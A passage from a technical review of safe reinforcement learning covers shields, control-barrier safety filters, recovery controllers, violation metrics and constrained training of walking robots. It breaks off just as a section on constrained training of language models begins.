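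Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their construction. If the environment does something outside the abstraction, the agent is treated as having won the game, so the shield is not required to protect the agent from then on. They accept that needing a model is unavoidable.

A shield also needs accurate information about the current state. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. On a physical robot, a shield would have to rely on sensors, and a wrong reading could cause it to allow an unsafe action.

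The rule, like a cost function, may omit a hazard. In the REVEL paper, Anderson and colleagues noted that correct safety specifications are hard to write and warned that non-expert users might trust a guarantee based on a poor specification or model.

No algorithm can decide, for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, whether an unsafe state is reachable. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for computing shields, therefore approximates the answer by checking a finite number of states in each region. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) verified controllers for systems with more than 800 dimensions, but only for linear systems with bounded noise and a fixed number of steps. For other systems, they suggest using a linear approximation and treating its error as noise.

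A worst-case shield may also be too strict to be useful. It would keep the robot off the ice even if the robot slid only once in a million visits. Some shields therefore allow an action if it doesn't increase the danger by more than a set factor. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields give no overall guarantee, because small permitted risks add up.

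They also proved that, once the rule allows some probability of failure, no shield can guarantee safety without restricting some safe policies. In their example, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and each state has one action that leads to failure. The rule allows failure half the time, so an agent may take the failing action in one state but not in both. The shield can check only what the agent does in the state it reached, so it has to block some safe agents to guarantee safety.

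### Accepting a learned model and a bounded error

Researchers who use learned models reply that a designer rarely knows the environment exactly, so a guarantee with a stated chance of error is more useful than a certain guarantee about a model that may be wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate a range for each unknown probability, then build a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the agent meets its safety threshold with the same confidence, during training and afterwards.

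If the robot has crossed the ice 50 times without sliding, the best single estimate of its chance of sliding is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate would let it cross freely. But at 95% confidence, the data show only that the chance is between zero and about 6%. If the rule allows a 1% risk per crossing, the robot needs 299 crossings without a slide to show, with the same confidence, that it meets the rule. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes broke the safety requirement, while shields based on ranges met it and allowed higher returns as the data grew.

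Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield allows every policy that is safe under all the models in the range. This is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues because the new shield gets more information from the agent. Before each step, the agent specifies how it will divide its remaining risk among the states it might reach. In the two-state example, it would have to specify in advance the state where it intends to take the risk, so the shield could allow the bad action there and block the one in the other state.

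Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer can get the data from records of earlier use or from a simulator. If the only way to learn about the ice is to send the robot across it, the 299 crossings happen before the guarantee applies. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE could start from a cautious model and refine it as data arrive, which would protect the first round but require some expert knowledge.

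Shielding guarantees are weaker when less is known about the environment. *RECREG* (2026) offers three versions of one shielding method. With a fully known model, it guarantees safety from the start of training. With a model estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. With no model, the method learns to predict danger directly, and the only guarantee is that these predictions converge. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a model. Its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and it leaves the early stages of training, when the critic is least reliable, to future work.

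## Safety filters and recovery controllers: measured violations during training

A shield needs a model of everything its environment can do, and few designers have one for a walking robot. Many roboticists therefore correct the agent's actions with a simpler model, which they learn from data or write by hand for only part of the robot. The correction can fail wherever the model is wrong, so roboticists judge these methods mainly by counting how often the agent breaks its limits during training.

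### The safety layer of 2018

An early method of this kind came from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They had in mind machines such as data-centre cooling systems, whose temperatures must stay below a limit from the first day of operation. Their model predicts the next value of a limited quantity from its current value c and the action a:

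next value ≈ c + g(s)·a

Here g(s) contains one number for each action component, giving that component's effect on the quantity in state s. A neural network with 10 hidden units, trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, computes g(s).

If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, the safety layer replaces the agent's action with the closest one that meets the limit:

safe action = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C)/(g·g))

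In an invented example, a ball at position 0.85 must not go above 0.9, and each step moves it by 0.1 times its velocity. If the agent chooses a velocity of 1, the model predicts a position of 0.95. λ is then 5, and the layer cuts the velocity to 0.5, which moves the ball exactly to 0.9. The formula is this short because it assumes at most one limit matters at a time.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in two simulated domains. In Ball, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a moving target in one or three dimensions. In Spaceship, it controls thrusters to reach a target between walls. They compared the layer with reward shaping that subtracted 1 point (Ball) or 1,000 points (Spaceship) whenever the agent was within a set margin of the boundary. They tried six margin widths and used the best one for each task.

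The agents with the safety layer never crossed a boundary in the test episodes that followed each training episode, in ten runs on each of four tasks. The penalised agents ended a significant share of their episodes by crossing one, whatever the width of the penalty margin. The best width differed between tasks without any pattern. In Spaceship, the agent performed worse with the penalty than without it. It lost 1,000 points on every step near a wall, so crashing quickly may have lost it fewer points than continuing.

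Dalal and colleagues varied only the width of the margin, so a smaller or larger penalty might have done better. Their count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Because the layer predicts only one step ahead, it cannot stop a ship already moving too fast, so they started the corrections early, at 0.05 from the wall in a corridor of width 1.

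The safety layer is now mainly of historical interest, but later filters still make the smallest change to an action that satisfies a limit.

### Slowing down near the edge

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 m/s. At half a metre it may approach at 0.5 m/s, and at the wall it must not approach at all. In a simulator with steps of length Δt, the condition becomes:

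h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) × h(now)

With αΔt below 1, h can shrink by a fixed fraction on each step but never becomes negative. The safety layer would have let the robot reach the limit in a single step.

The function must be chosen so that, in every safe state, at least one available action meets the condition. Distance to a wall works for a robot that can change its velocity instantly, but not for a heavy one that needs room to brake. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) explain in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that finding and verifying a suitable function becomes harder as the state gets more dimensions. They instead train a backup policy that steers the system into a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. Their filter allows only actions after which the backup policy can still do this. The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics, and they tested systems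 with up to 10 state dimensions, whereas Humanoid has 348.

### What a safety reward adds to a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier function on a humanoid by simplifying the robot. For avoiding obstacles, they treated it as a point whose velocity the policy controls directly. During training in simulation, a filter corrected the policy's velocity v to a safe velocity v_safe, and the agent also received a safety reward:

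r = min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term is negative when the proposed velocity violates the barrier condition, and its size depends on how severe the violation is. The other terms subtract up to 1 point, depending on how much the filter changes the velocity. The constant σ sets how quickly this second penalty grows.

To separate the effects of the filter and the reward, Yang and colleagues trained four agents to steer a point around obstacles to a goal. All four had the ordinary task reward, with a 1-point penalty for a collision and an alive bonus of 0.01 per step. The table shows how often each agent reached the goal in 1,000 test environments.

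| Used in training | Success with the filter on in testing | Success with the filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on during testing, the safety reward made almost no difference to the success rate (99.0% against 98.8%). With the filter off, the reward raised the success rate of agents trained with a filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. The agent trained with a filter but no safety reward did worse in this test than the agent trained without a filter. Quint and colleagues saw the same effect in *Space Invaders* when they stopped blocking actions.

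The filter helped mainly during training, when both agents that used it avoided violations and learned faster. It improved the finished policy little, since the agent trained on the safety reward alone succeeded in 91.9% of environments without any filter. The difference was larger when random disturbances affected the agents' motion in both training and testing. When tested without a filter under these conditions, the agent trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained on the reward alone.

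A theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, helps explain the low figure of 38.7%. It assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the viability kernel. An agent that learns the best policy under this filter earns as much as the best safe policy, provided that the filter stays on. As with a shield that replaces actions, the agent has no reason to learn which actions are safe. The designer therefore needs no safety reward in theory if the filter stays on, but has to teach the agent to avoid unsafe actions if the filter will be removed.

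*CBF-RL* does this with a reward. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) instead trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrected actions, giving up to six times the normal weight to steps where the filter corrected the action. It also penalizes constraint violations, but according to the paper this penalty only sharpens the policy's behaviour at the boundary.

Some researchers train the filter with penalties. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter loses a fixed amount of reward whenever the system breaks a limit, regardless of the size of the violation. It also loses reward for changing the controller's action. The designer has to balance the two penalties, so this approach still requires choosing a penalty weight.

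Yang and colleagues also transferred their policies to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, without a filter or further training. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and slowed or turned to avoid them, even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It climbed 14-centimetre stairs by feel, since that policy had no view of the ground. On 30-centimetre steps, a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down. The researchers had also changed the rewards for lifting the feet and added a penalty for force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. Because all the training took place in simulation, these trials don't show whether a filter can protect a real robot while it learns.

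### Stricter height limits for the walking robots

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn the barrier function from the agent's own experience. Their function B has the opposite sign convention: it is low at the start and high in unsafe states. Suppose B is at most η at the start, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by no more than c per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most:

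(η + cT)/ν

Even a small average rise adds up over a long episode. If ν is 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a c of 0.001 is enough to make the bound useless.

The researchers tested this method, KBSE, on the standard walking robots with stricter height limits than the healthy ranges in Gymnasium, 10 centimetres higher for Hopper and Walker2D and 5 centimetres higher for Ant and Humanoid. (An appendix gives 1.1 metres for Humanoid instead of 1.05.) The angle limits match the standard ones. The table's last column gives the highest return among four Lagrangian agents, with the cost per test episode in brackets. The finished KBSE policies had zero cost in testing on all of these robots.

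| Robot | Limits | Violations while KBSE trained | Return of KBSE | Best Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | above 0.8 m, within 0.2 radians | 5,250 | 3,204 | 2,992 (0) |
| Walker2D | above 0.9 m, within 1 radian | 7,289 | 3,820 | 2,042 (21.2) |
| Ant | above 0.25 m | 105,113 | 5,820 | 1,404 (50) |
| Humanoid | above 1.05 m | 923 | 5,483 | 5,470 (0) |

Ant fell below its body height limit on about 18% of its 600,000 training steps. Majumdar and colleagues explain that it can run faster by bending its legs more, which lowers its body into the unsafe region. The standard task encourages this, because a body height between 0.20 and 0.25 metres still earns the full alive bonus, along with the extra reward for speed. A separate limit classifies the crouch as unsafe without changing the reward for running. After training, Ant stayed above the limit and still averaged almost 5 m/s,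 so it didn't need to crouch to run fast.

The Humanoid result is less impressive. About 5,000 of its 5,483 points come from the alive bonus, and the rest correspond to a speed of roughly 0.4 m/s. Staying above a height limit is easier at that speed.

The violation counts are high partly because the published algorithm starts correcting only when the robot is already in an unsafe state. It then fits a linear model to recent steps and looks for the closest action that should bring the robot back to a safe state.

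Majumdar and colleagues don't report training violations for the Lagrangian agents, arguing that those methods don't set a limit on the probability of a violation. But they could have counted the steps any agent spends below a given height, whatever its algorithm. Without those counts, the experiment shows that KBSE produced good final policies, but not that it made training safer.

Relaxing Hopper's height limit reduced its violations from 3,745 at 0.8 metres to 2,155 at 0.75 and none at 0.7. (The count for 0.8 metres differs from the 5,250 in the main results.) Hopper probably still fell with the limit at 0.7 metres, but Gymnasium ends the episode when it drops to that height, so the robot takes no further steps that could be counted as violations.

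The method also gives a lower bound on the probability that each finished policy stays safe: 96% for Hopper, 92% for Walker2D, 87% for Humanoid and 73% for Ant. These bounds may be too optimistic. The barrier condition has to hold in every state, but the printed formula for c takes the minimum over states, so c can reflect only the state where the condition is easiest to meet.

### Handing control to a recovery controller

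A filter changes one action at a time, but a robot that is losing its balance may need many coordinated movements to recover. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand and colleagues give control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot's height and tilt move too far from an upright stance. The recovery controller stays in charge until the robot is close to upright again. The permitted range of height and tilt starts small and grows during training.

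These takeovers cause a problem for learning. PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected. If the recovery controller chose the action, PPO would adjust the policy for a decision the policy didn't make. Daneshmand and colleagues correct this by including only the agent's own steps in the update:

gradient = E[(sum of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) over the agent's own steps) × return]

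The return still covers the whole episode, so an agent that repeatedly needs rescuing earns less. They prove that this formula gives the correct gradient for the agent and controller working together. They also train the agent to imitate the controller, but only on successful recoveries.

The researchers compared SafeExplorer with plain PPO and with two constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. For the constrained agents, each unhealthy termination had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.05 per episode. The robots were Ant, a version of Half Cheetah whose episodes end when it falls, and a simulated Unitree Go1. The table gives the average number of falls over a whole training run. The last column adds the falls from training the recovery controller.

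| Robot | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SafeExplorer | SafeExplorer with its controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 3,899 | 17 | 9 | 15 | 183 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 | 18,589 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 | 6,299 |

If a suitable controller already exists, SafeExplorer has about a quarter as many falls as PPO-Lagrangian on Ant and a fifteenth as many on Go1. It also earned more reward on all three robots, with returns of 2,698 against 1,530 on Ant. But when the controller's own falls are included, PPO-Lagrangian has about a fifth as many falls as SafeExplorer on Ant. Several training runs can share one controller, and on Ant SafeExplorer would have fewer total falls from the seventh run onward. On Half Cheetah, it would have more falls however many runs shared the controller, though the difference (15 against 9) is within the variation between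 runs.

The constrained agents also had a harder task, since they had to learn to avoid falls without a controller to rescue them. They exceeded their limit on falls on both Ant and Go1. By the end of training on Go1, CPO fell in about 96% of episodes, when the limit was 5%. Daneshmand and colleagues used default settings for both algorithms, so tuning might have helped. A robot that fell in 5% of full-length episodes would have had about 400 falls on Ant and 800 on Go1. SafeExplorer had more falls than that on Ant and nearly as many on Go1.

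The method depends heavily on the quality of the recovery controller. Ant's controller failed in 8.7% of its takeovers, but SafeExplorer still reached a return of 2,250 in all ten runs. Versions that didn't imitate successful recoveries reached it in at most two. In tests on Walker2D, training with poor controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as training with none. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend testing a controller on states close to a fall before using it for training. They also treat the controller as permanent. At the end of training on Go1, it was still in control for about 5% of steps.

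### What a total leaves out

A fall that ends the episode is easy to count, but if the robot can carry on after breaking a limit, the total number of unsafe steps doesn't show how long each violation lasted. The 105,113 unsafe steps in the kernel-based Ant experiment could have been many brief dips or fewer long crouches. Long violations are often worse. For example, a motor may survive ten separate seconds above its temperature limit but burn out after ten consecutive seconds.

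Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed measuring this with expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, so in a 50-step episode, eight unsafe steps in a row give 0.16 and eight isolated ones give 0.02. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average the worst tenth of these values in each third of training.

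One test of EMCC used a task in which an agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle. CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost over the worse half of episodes, had the same cost rate of 0.11 during training. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's longest violations lasted about half an episode. WCSAC's finished policy had a cost of only 0.01 per episode, while CPO's had a cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, so a comparison of the finished policies alone would favour the algorithm with the longer violations during training.

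Episodes that end early can also make an agent look safer than it is. Early in training on a Hopper with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, which enforces the limit with a smoothed barrier penalty. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter, which left less time to accumulate cost. On EMCC, which adjusts for episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian scored worse (0.85) than SAC-LB (0.76).

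That gap may partly reflect how Eckel and colleagues calculated the scores. They took the highest value from batches of ten or more episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but from single episodes for SAC-LB and WCSAC, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. This weakens the Hopper comparison but strengthens the one between CPO and WCSAC, since CPO scored lower even though the calculation tends to raise its score.

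A low EMCC doesn't guarantee safety either. In the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area, spending about 9 of its 50 steps there in every episode. Its EMCC was only 0.19, although its cost was almost twice the limit. The measure also helps little with falls that end the episode, because each one produces a single unsafe step.

*CRAX* uses another measure, the total amount by which an agent exceeds its cost limit over all of training. An agent that stays within the limit scores zero, even if it has many small violations. The penalty method P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the largest total excess on every task but one. On Humanoid with a speed limit, its average cost was more than twice the cost limit.

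## Trials on physical legged robots

Roboticists usually train a walking policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot, where it stops learning. Bonuses, penalties and constraints shape the policy during training, but nothing enforces them afterwards. A hardware trial tests whether the resulting behaviour carries over to a robot with real motors, friction and sensor noise.

### Limits in place of reward weights

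Rewards for real legged robots are usually more complicated than Humanoid's. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, list earlier controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and say that tuning the weights often takes several months. Many of these terms stand in for limits, such as the most torque a motor can safely produce. They kept three reward terms, for following a velocity command, using less torque and moving smoothly, and expressed everything else as 11 constraints. The reward-only controller they built for comparison had 12 terms.

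The designer still must specify 14 things, but 11 of them are now limits. A limit of 7 centimetres on foot clearance has a plain meaning, whereas a weight of 0.06 on smoothness means something only in relation to the other weights. The training software can also read the torque and speed limits from the robot's description file.

Training used a version of IPO, the logarithmic-barrier method. For each constraint, it adds log(d − J_c)/t to the objective, a term that drops steeply as the cost J_c approaches the limit d. If the policy is already over a limit, the algorithm loosens that limit and tightens it again as the policy improves. The constant t must still be chosen. With t = 1,000, the robot's body moved too much in directions nobody had commanded (0.45 against a limit of 0.35). With t = 10, the robot kept well inside every limit but followed commands less closely. A value of 100 worked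 for all the robots.

In simulation, Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They still tuned the weight on torque for each robot and scaled the limits on body and foot height to its size. For Atlas, they also raised the limit on foot slip from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s and chose the permitted hip angles by watching videos of the robot walking.

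Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors on stairs, leaves, loose planks and slippery hills. Raibo ran over grass at 2 m/s and climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s. The researchers recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data and checked the three constraints that the sensors could measure directly. Joint angles were outside their range in 0.7% of readings, joint speeds in 0.1% and torques in 0.2%, all below the limit of 2.5%.

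These percentages are averages over 12 joints. A limit of 2.5% would let one joint be out of range 30% of the time, and the measured 0.7% corresponds to one joint being out of range about 8% of the time. The result is still informative because the network on the robot was never trained under the constraints. It used only information a real robot can sense, and it learned to imitate another network that had been trained under them.

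The comparison with the reward-only controller took place in simulation. When Kim and colleagues transferred both methods from Raibo to the heavier ANYmal C without retuning, the constrained controller still followed commands well, but the reward-only one did not. On Raibo, the reward-only controller had followed commands more accurately, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the constrained controller. Using a different formula for the constrained controller's tracking reward, with new weights, closed almost all of that gap, which shows that the form of the reward mattered even with constraints.

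They also measured engineering effort by counting rounds of training. Starting from a simulated robot that dragged its body, slipped and had no regular gait, they needed nine rounds to fix all three problems with penalties and three with constraints. But they ran both searches themselves, and often changed a penalty weight by a factor of 100 at a time. A finer search might have taken a different number of rounds.

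### Constraints as Terminations

A method from 2024 needs no barrier and no separate estimate of each cost. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), treat each violation as a chance that the agent's reward stops for good. The chance is:

δ = max over constraints i of p_i^max × clip(c_i⁺ / c_i^max, 0, 1)

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent excess. The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer chooses p_i^max, the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. The simulated robot carries on after a violation, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as partly over by multiplying the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ.

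Two of the paper's limits are 3 newton-metres of torque and 16 radians per second of joint speed, both with p^max at 0.25. Suppose a knee produces 3.6 newton-metres and the largest recent excess is 1.5. The scaled violation is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. On the same step, a joint turns at 18 radians per second, and the largest recent excess is 10. The scaled violation is 2/10 = 0.2, which gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. δ is the larger of the two results, 0.10.

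If the robot would otherwise earn 1 point per step forever, with gamma at 0.99, the violation reduces its return, counted from this step, from 100 to 90. The violation increases the return only if it raises later rewards by more than about 11%. A robot that made the same violation on every step would have a return of only 8.3.

CaT therefore falls between the two approaches. The designer states each limit in physical units, as with a constraint, but the limit affects the agent only through lost reward, as with a penalty. The penalty partly adjusts itself. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, a violation loses the agent 10 times as much reward, whereas a fixed penalty would need retuning. As the robot improves, c_i^max shrinks, so the same excess torque loses more reward. But the designer cannot specify a particular violation rate and must still choose p^max.

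Chane-Sane and colleagues set p^max to 1 for collisions and foot forces, which they call hard constraints. For all other constraints, they raised p^max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Even under a hard constraint, a small excess can produce a low δ. For example, if the foot force limit is 50 newtons and the largest recent excess is 40, a force of 60 newtons gives a δ of only 0.25.

The gradual approach was necessary for the robot, which had more than 60 constraints. In simulation, agents learned nothing if every constraint was hard or if any violation ended the reward completely, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never received a useful signal. CaT reached a return of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version of P3O, the method that penalises only cost above the limit, reached 593 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time.

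The researchers tested three versions of CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, over an obstacle course. External cameras tracked the robot and supplied the shape of the ground. One version rewarded the robot for following a velocity command, and another made following the command a constraint too. Both applied style rules, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. The third version applied them everywhere. Each entry in the table covers 40 attempts, 10 with each of four trained policies, and gives the success rate, with the share of time over the torque limit in brackets.

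| Obstacle | Command as reward | Command as constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% (0.08%) | 97.5% (0.5%) | 50% (2.5%) |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% (0.3%) | 85% (1.8%) | 40% (4.8%) |
| Slope | 97.5% (0.3%) | 95% (1.2%) | 30% (2.0%) |
| Platform | 77.5% (1.1%) | 85% (3.4%) | 17.5% (5.4%) |

The third version shows that an unsuitable constraint can do harm. A robot cannot climb a platform as high as its own body while keeping that body level, and trying to do both also increased excess torque.

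The first version often did not attempt the stairs sideways, much as simulated robots with a large alive bonus do not attempt to walk. Making the command a constraint doubled the success rate there but led to more torque violations on every obstacle. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version explores unsafe movements more readily to meet the command. The formula may also contribute because it counts only the largest violation, so a robot that is already losing reward for standing still can slightly exceed its torque limit without losing more.

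### When a violation makes penalties cheaper

The formula for CaT assumes that rewards are never negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters in a study of a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. All the study's results come from simulation, but the problem it describes would affect a policy for a physical robot in the same way.

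Designers usually penalize wasted power and jerky movement. Under CaT, a violation multiplies the whole reward, including these penalties, by 1 − δ, so a robot that breaks a limit is penalized less for wasting power, and hardly at all when δ is close to 1. Violations and wasted power tend to occur together, since a joint that exceeds its torque limit also uses a lot of power.

However, the violation also shrinks the task reward by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty on that step stays the same. If the agent's return from that step on is G, the violation changes it by −δG. The agent therefore gains only if G is negative, which is the same sign problem that early termination has. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 points per step for its task and loses 0.8 for effort. With gamma at 0.99, G is −30, and a violation with a δ of 0.25 raises its return by 7.5 points. The three reward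 terms that Kim and colleagues first used are all penalties, so under CaT their robots could have gained from every violation.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrote each penalty as a reward for the opposite behaviour. For a group of motors using power P, they add a multiple of exp(−P/μ), where μ is half the motors' nominal peak power. The reward is largest when the motors use no power and falls to 14% of that at peak power. This is the same as giving an alive bonus of 1 and subtracting a penalty between 0 and 1, so the constraint now works because the robot has a steady bonus to lose.

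They derived this rule but did not train a version with ordinary penalties, so how much it helps in practice is unknown. They did compare the full set of constraints with the hard ones alone. Adding the soft constraints cut the time over the knee's torque limit from 13.9% to 0.006%, but cut the time over the speed limit only from 22.7% to 11.6%. The most distant targets were 2.5 metres away, as far as the robot could travel in a 10-second episode at its limit of 0.25 m/s. The robot broke the limit when obeying it would have meant losing too much reward, as an agent facing a penalty would.

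Duburcq and colleagues had made the same choice for the Atalante exoskeleton in 2022. Every term in their reward lies between 0 and 1, and breaking a limit ends the episode. The limits include a minimum distance of 2 centimetres between the feet, a maximum power of 3 kilowatts and a maximum speed at which joints may hit their mechanical stops, which they estimated from tests on the real machine. Abrupt termination worked here although it had failed on Solo-12, likely in part because Atalante had far fewer limits. The researchers also started each episode close to a feasible standing or walking posture, so an untrained policy did not break a limit immediately.

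The researchers tried replacing the exoskeleton's whole reward with an alive bonus of 1 point per step. Training went about as well as with the full reward for the first 25 million steps, then slowed and ended slightly worse. With suitable termination rules, the exoskeleton learned most of what it needed to stay up from the bonus alone. Removing the termination rules instead made training about three times as fast, but the researchers judged the resulting policy too dangerous for the real device.

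Duburcq and colleagues added the terms for one safety measure, smooth movement, directly to the function that the training algorithm minimises instead of to the reward. Jerky movement can injure patients with fragile bones, but an agent will ignore a reward for smoothness if smoother movement makes falls more likely.

The researchers tested the policy on the physical exoskeleton by pushing and pulling users and dummies of different weights from several directions. The policy recovered its balance with small steps or by rocking on its feet, although it had trained with a single average patient and only with pushes at the pelvis. It also transferred to several exoskeleton units, despite worn hardware and friction that differed from the simulator's. The researchers judged these tests by eye and published no count of pushes or falls.

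### A probability target for a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues started from a target that a designer can state directly: the robot may break its safety limits in at most 10% of episodes, or 5% for the drone. They turned this target, p, into a cost for each step of an episode with N steps:

unsafe step: 1 − p/N

safe step: −(p/N) × (1 − e^(−h))

The number h is zero at the edge of the safe set and increases as you move inward. The constraint requires the expected total cost to be zero or less.

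For the humanoid, a Unitree G1, p is 0.1 and an episode has 500 steps. An unsafe step incurs a penalty of 0.9998. A safe step earns a credit of up to 0.0002, but almost none if the robot stands close to the edge. The robot therefore needs about ten entirely safe episodes to offset one unsafe step. The credit is a bonus for safe states, but it can only offset unsafe steps, and the agent cannot trade it for speed.

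Without discounting, a policy that meets this constraint breaks its limits in at most 10% of episodes. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, and at that setting the bound that Mestres and colleagues prove for the G1 is about 3. This bound guarantees nothing, because a probability can never exceed 1.

Their guarantee for training is separate. After each ordinary update, the algorithm estimates whether the new policy would move towards the cost limit too fast. If so, it replaces the update with the closest one that would not. This works like a control barrier filter, but on changes in the policy instead of individual actions. The proof holds only if each update uses enough episodes to make the estimates accurate. With 160,000 network weights, gradient components of up to 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure per update, the formula gives roughly 600 million episodes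 per update. The G1 runs simulated at most 4,096 robots at once. The researchers note that the policies were safer in practice than the loose bounds suggest.

The measured violation rates come from simulated training, with five runs per method. When the G1 learned to walk, squat and crawl, the new method violated the limits in far fewer episodes than plain PPO. On squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance, and it was safer and performed better than CPO. But PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well as the new method. Mestres and colleagues raise the common objection that a designer cannot know the right penalty weight in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO unstable, though they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

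The constraint was added to a walking reward that kept the usual bonuses, including a small alive bonus of 0.05 points per step and larger rewards for standing upright and at the right height.

The trained policies then ran on a physical G1 and a small Crazyflie drone without further learning. The drone avoided obstacles moving towards it and stayed inside its arena. The paper does not report the number of runs or violations for either robot, so it does not show whether the G1 met its 10% target or the drone its 5% target. If the runs are independent, 29 episodes in a row without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 10%, and 59 are enough for 5%. At 10 seconds per episode, this would have taken about 5 minutes of walking and 10 minutes of flying.

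### How much a few runs can establish

Hardware trials are good evidence that a policy transfers from simulation. A simulator can omit a loose joint or a patient's own movements, and a policy that depends on their absence will fail on the real machine. Raibo's 25 minutes of data and Atalante's tests with different users both rule out a major failure of this kind.

The trials are weaker evidence about rare events. Solo-12 climbed the stairs forwards in all 40 attempts with the first version of CaT. These attempts came from only four trained policies, so they may not be independent, and even if they were, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. On the platform, the difference between success rates of 77.5% and 85% is three successes out of 40, which could easily be chance.

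Limits on torque and impact are meant to prevent falls and wear, which only trials on a physical robot can fully reveal. So far, roboticists have mostly measured substitutes for these harms. Chane-Sane and colleagues recorded time over the torque limit, and Kim and colleagues also recorded joint angles and speeds. Neither trial measured whether the motors lasted longer. Success rates also count both falls and refusals to move as failures, although only falls damage the robot.

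None of these studies compared constraints on hardware with a carefully tuned bonus or penalty. *CBF-RL* tested a humanoid trained without its barrier method, but other rewards also differed between the two policies. The comparison matters because a well-chosen penalty matched the constrained method on the simulated squatting task. To settle the question on a real robot, researchers would have to put as much effort into tuning the reward as into designing the constraints, then run both policies many times on the same course. Even that would test only finished policies, since these robots did all their learning in simulation.

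## Experiments with language models and tutoring systems

A developer who wants a language model to be both helpful and harmless can train it to maximise a helpfulness score minus a fixed multiple of a harm score, or to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A robot's fall can be detected from the height of its torso, but harm in text has no such direct measurement, so developers usually train a second neural network to score harm and apply the limit to that network's output.

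### Safe RLHF

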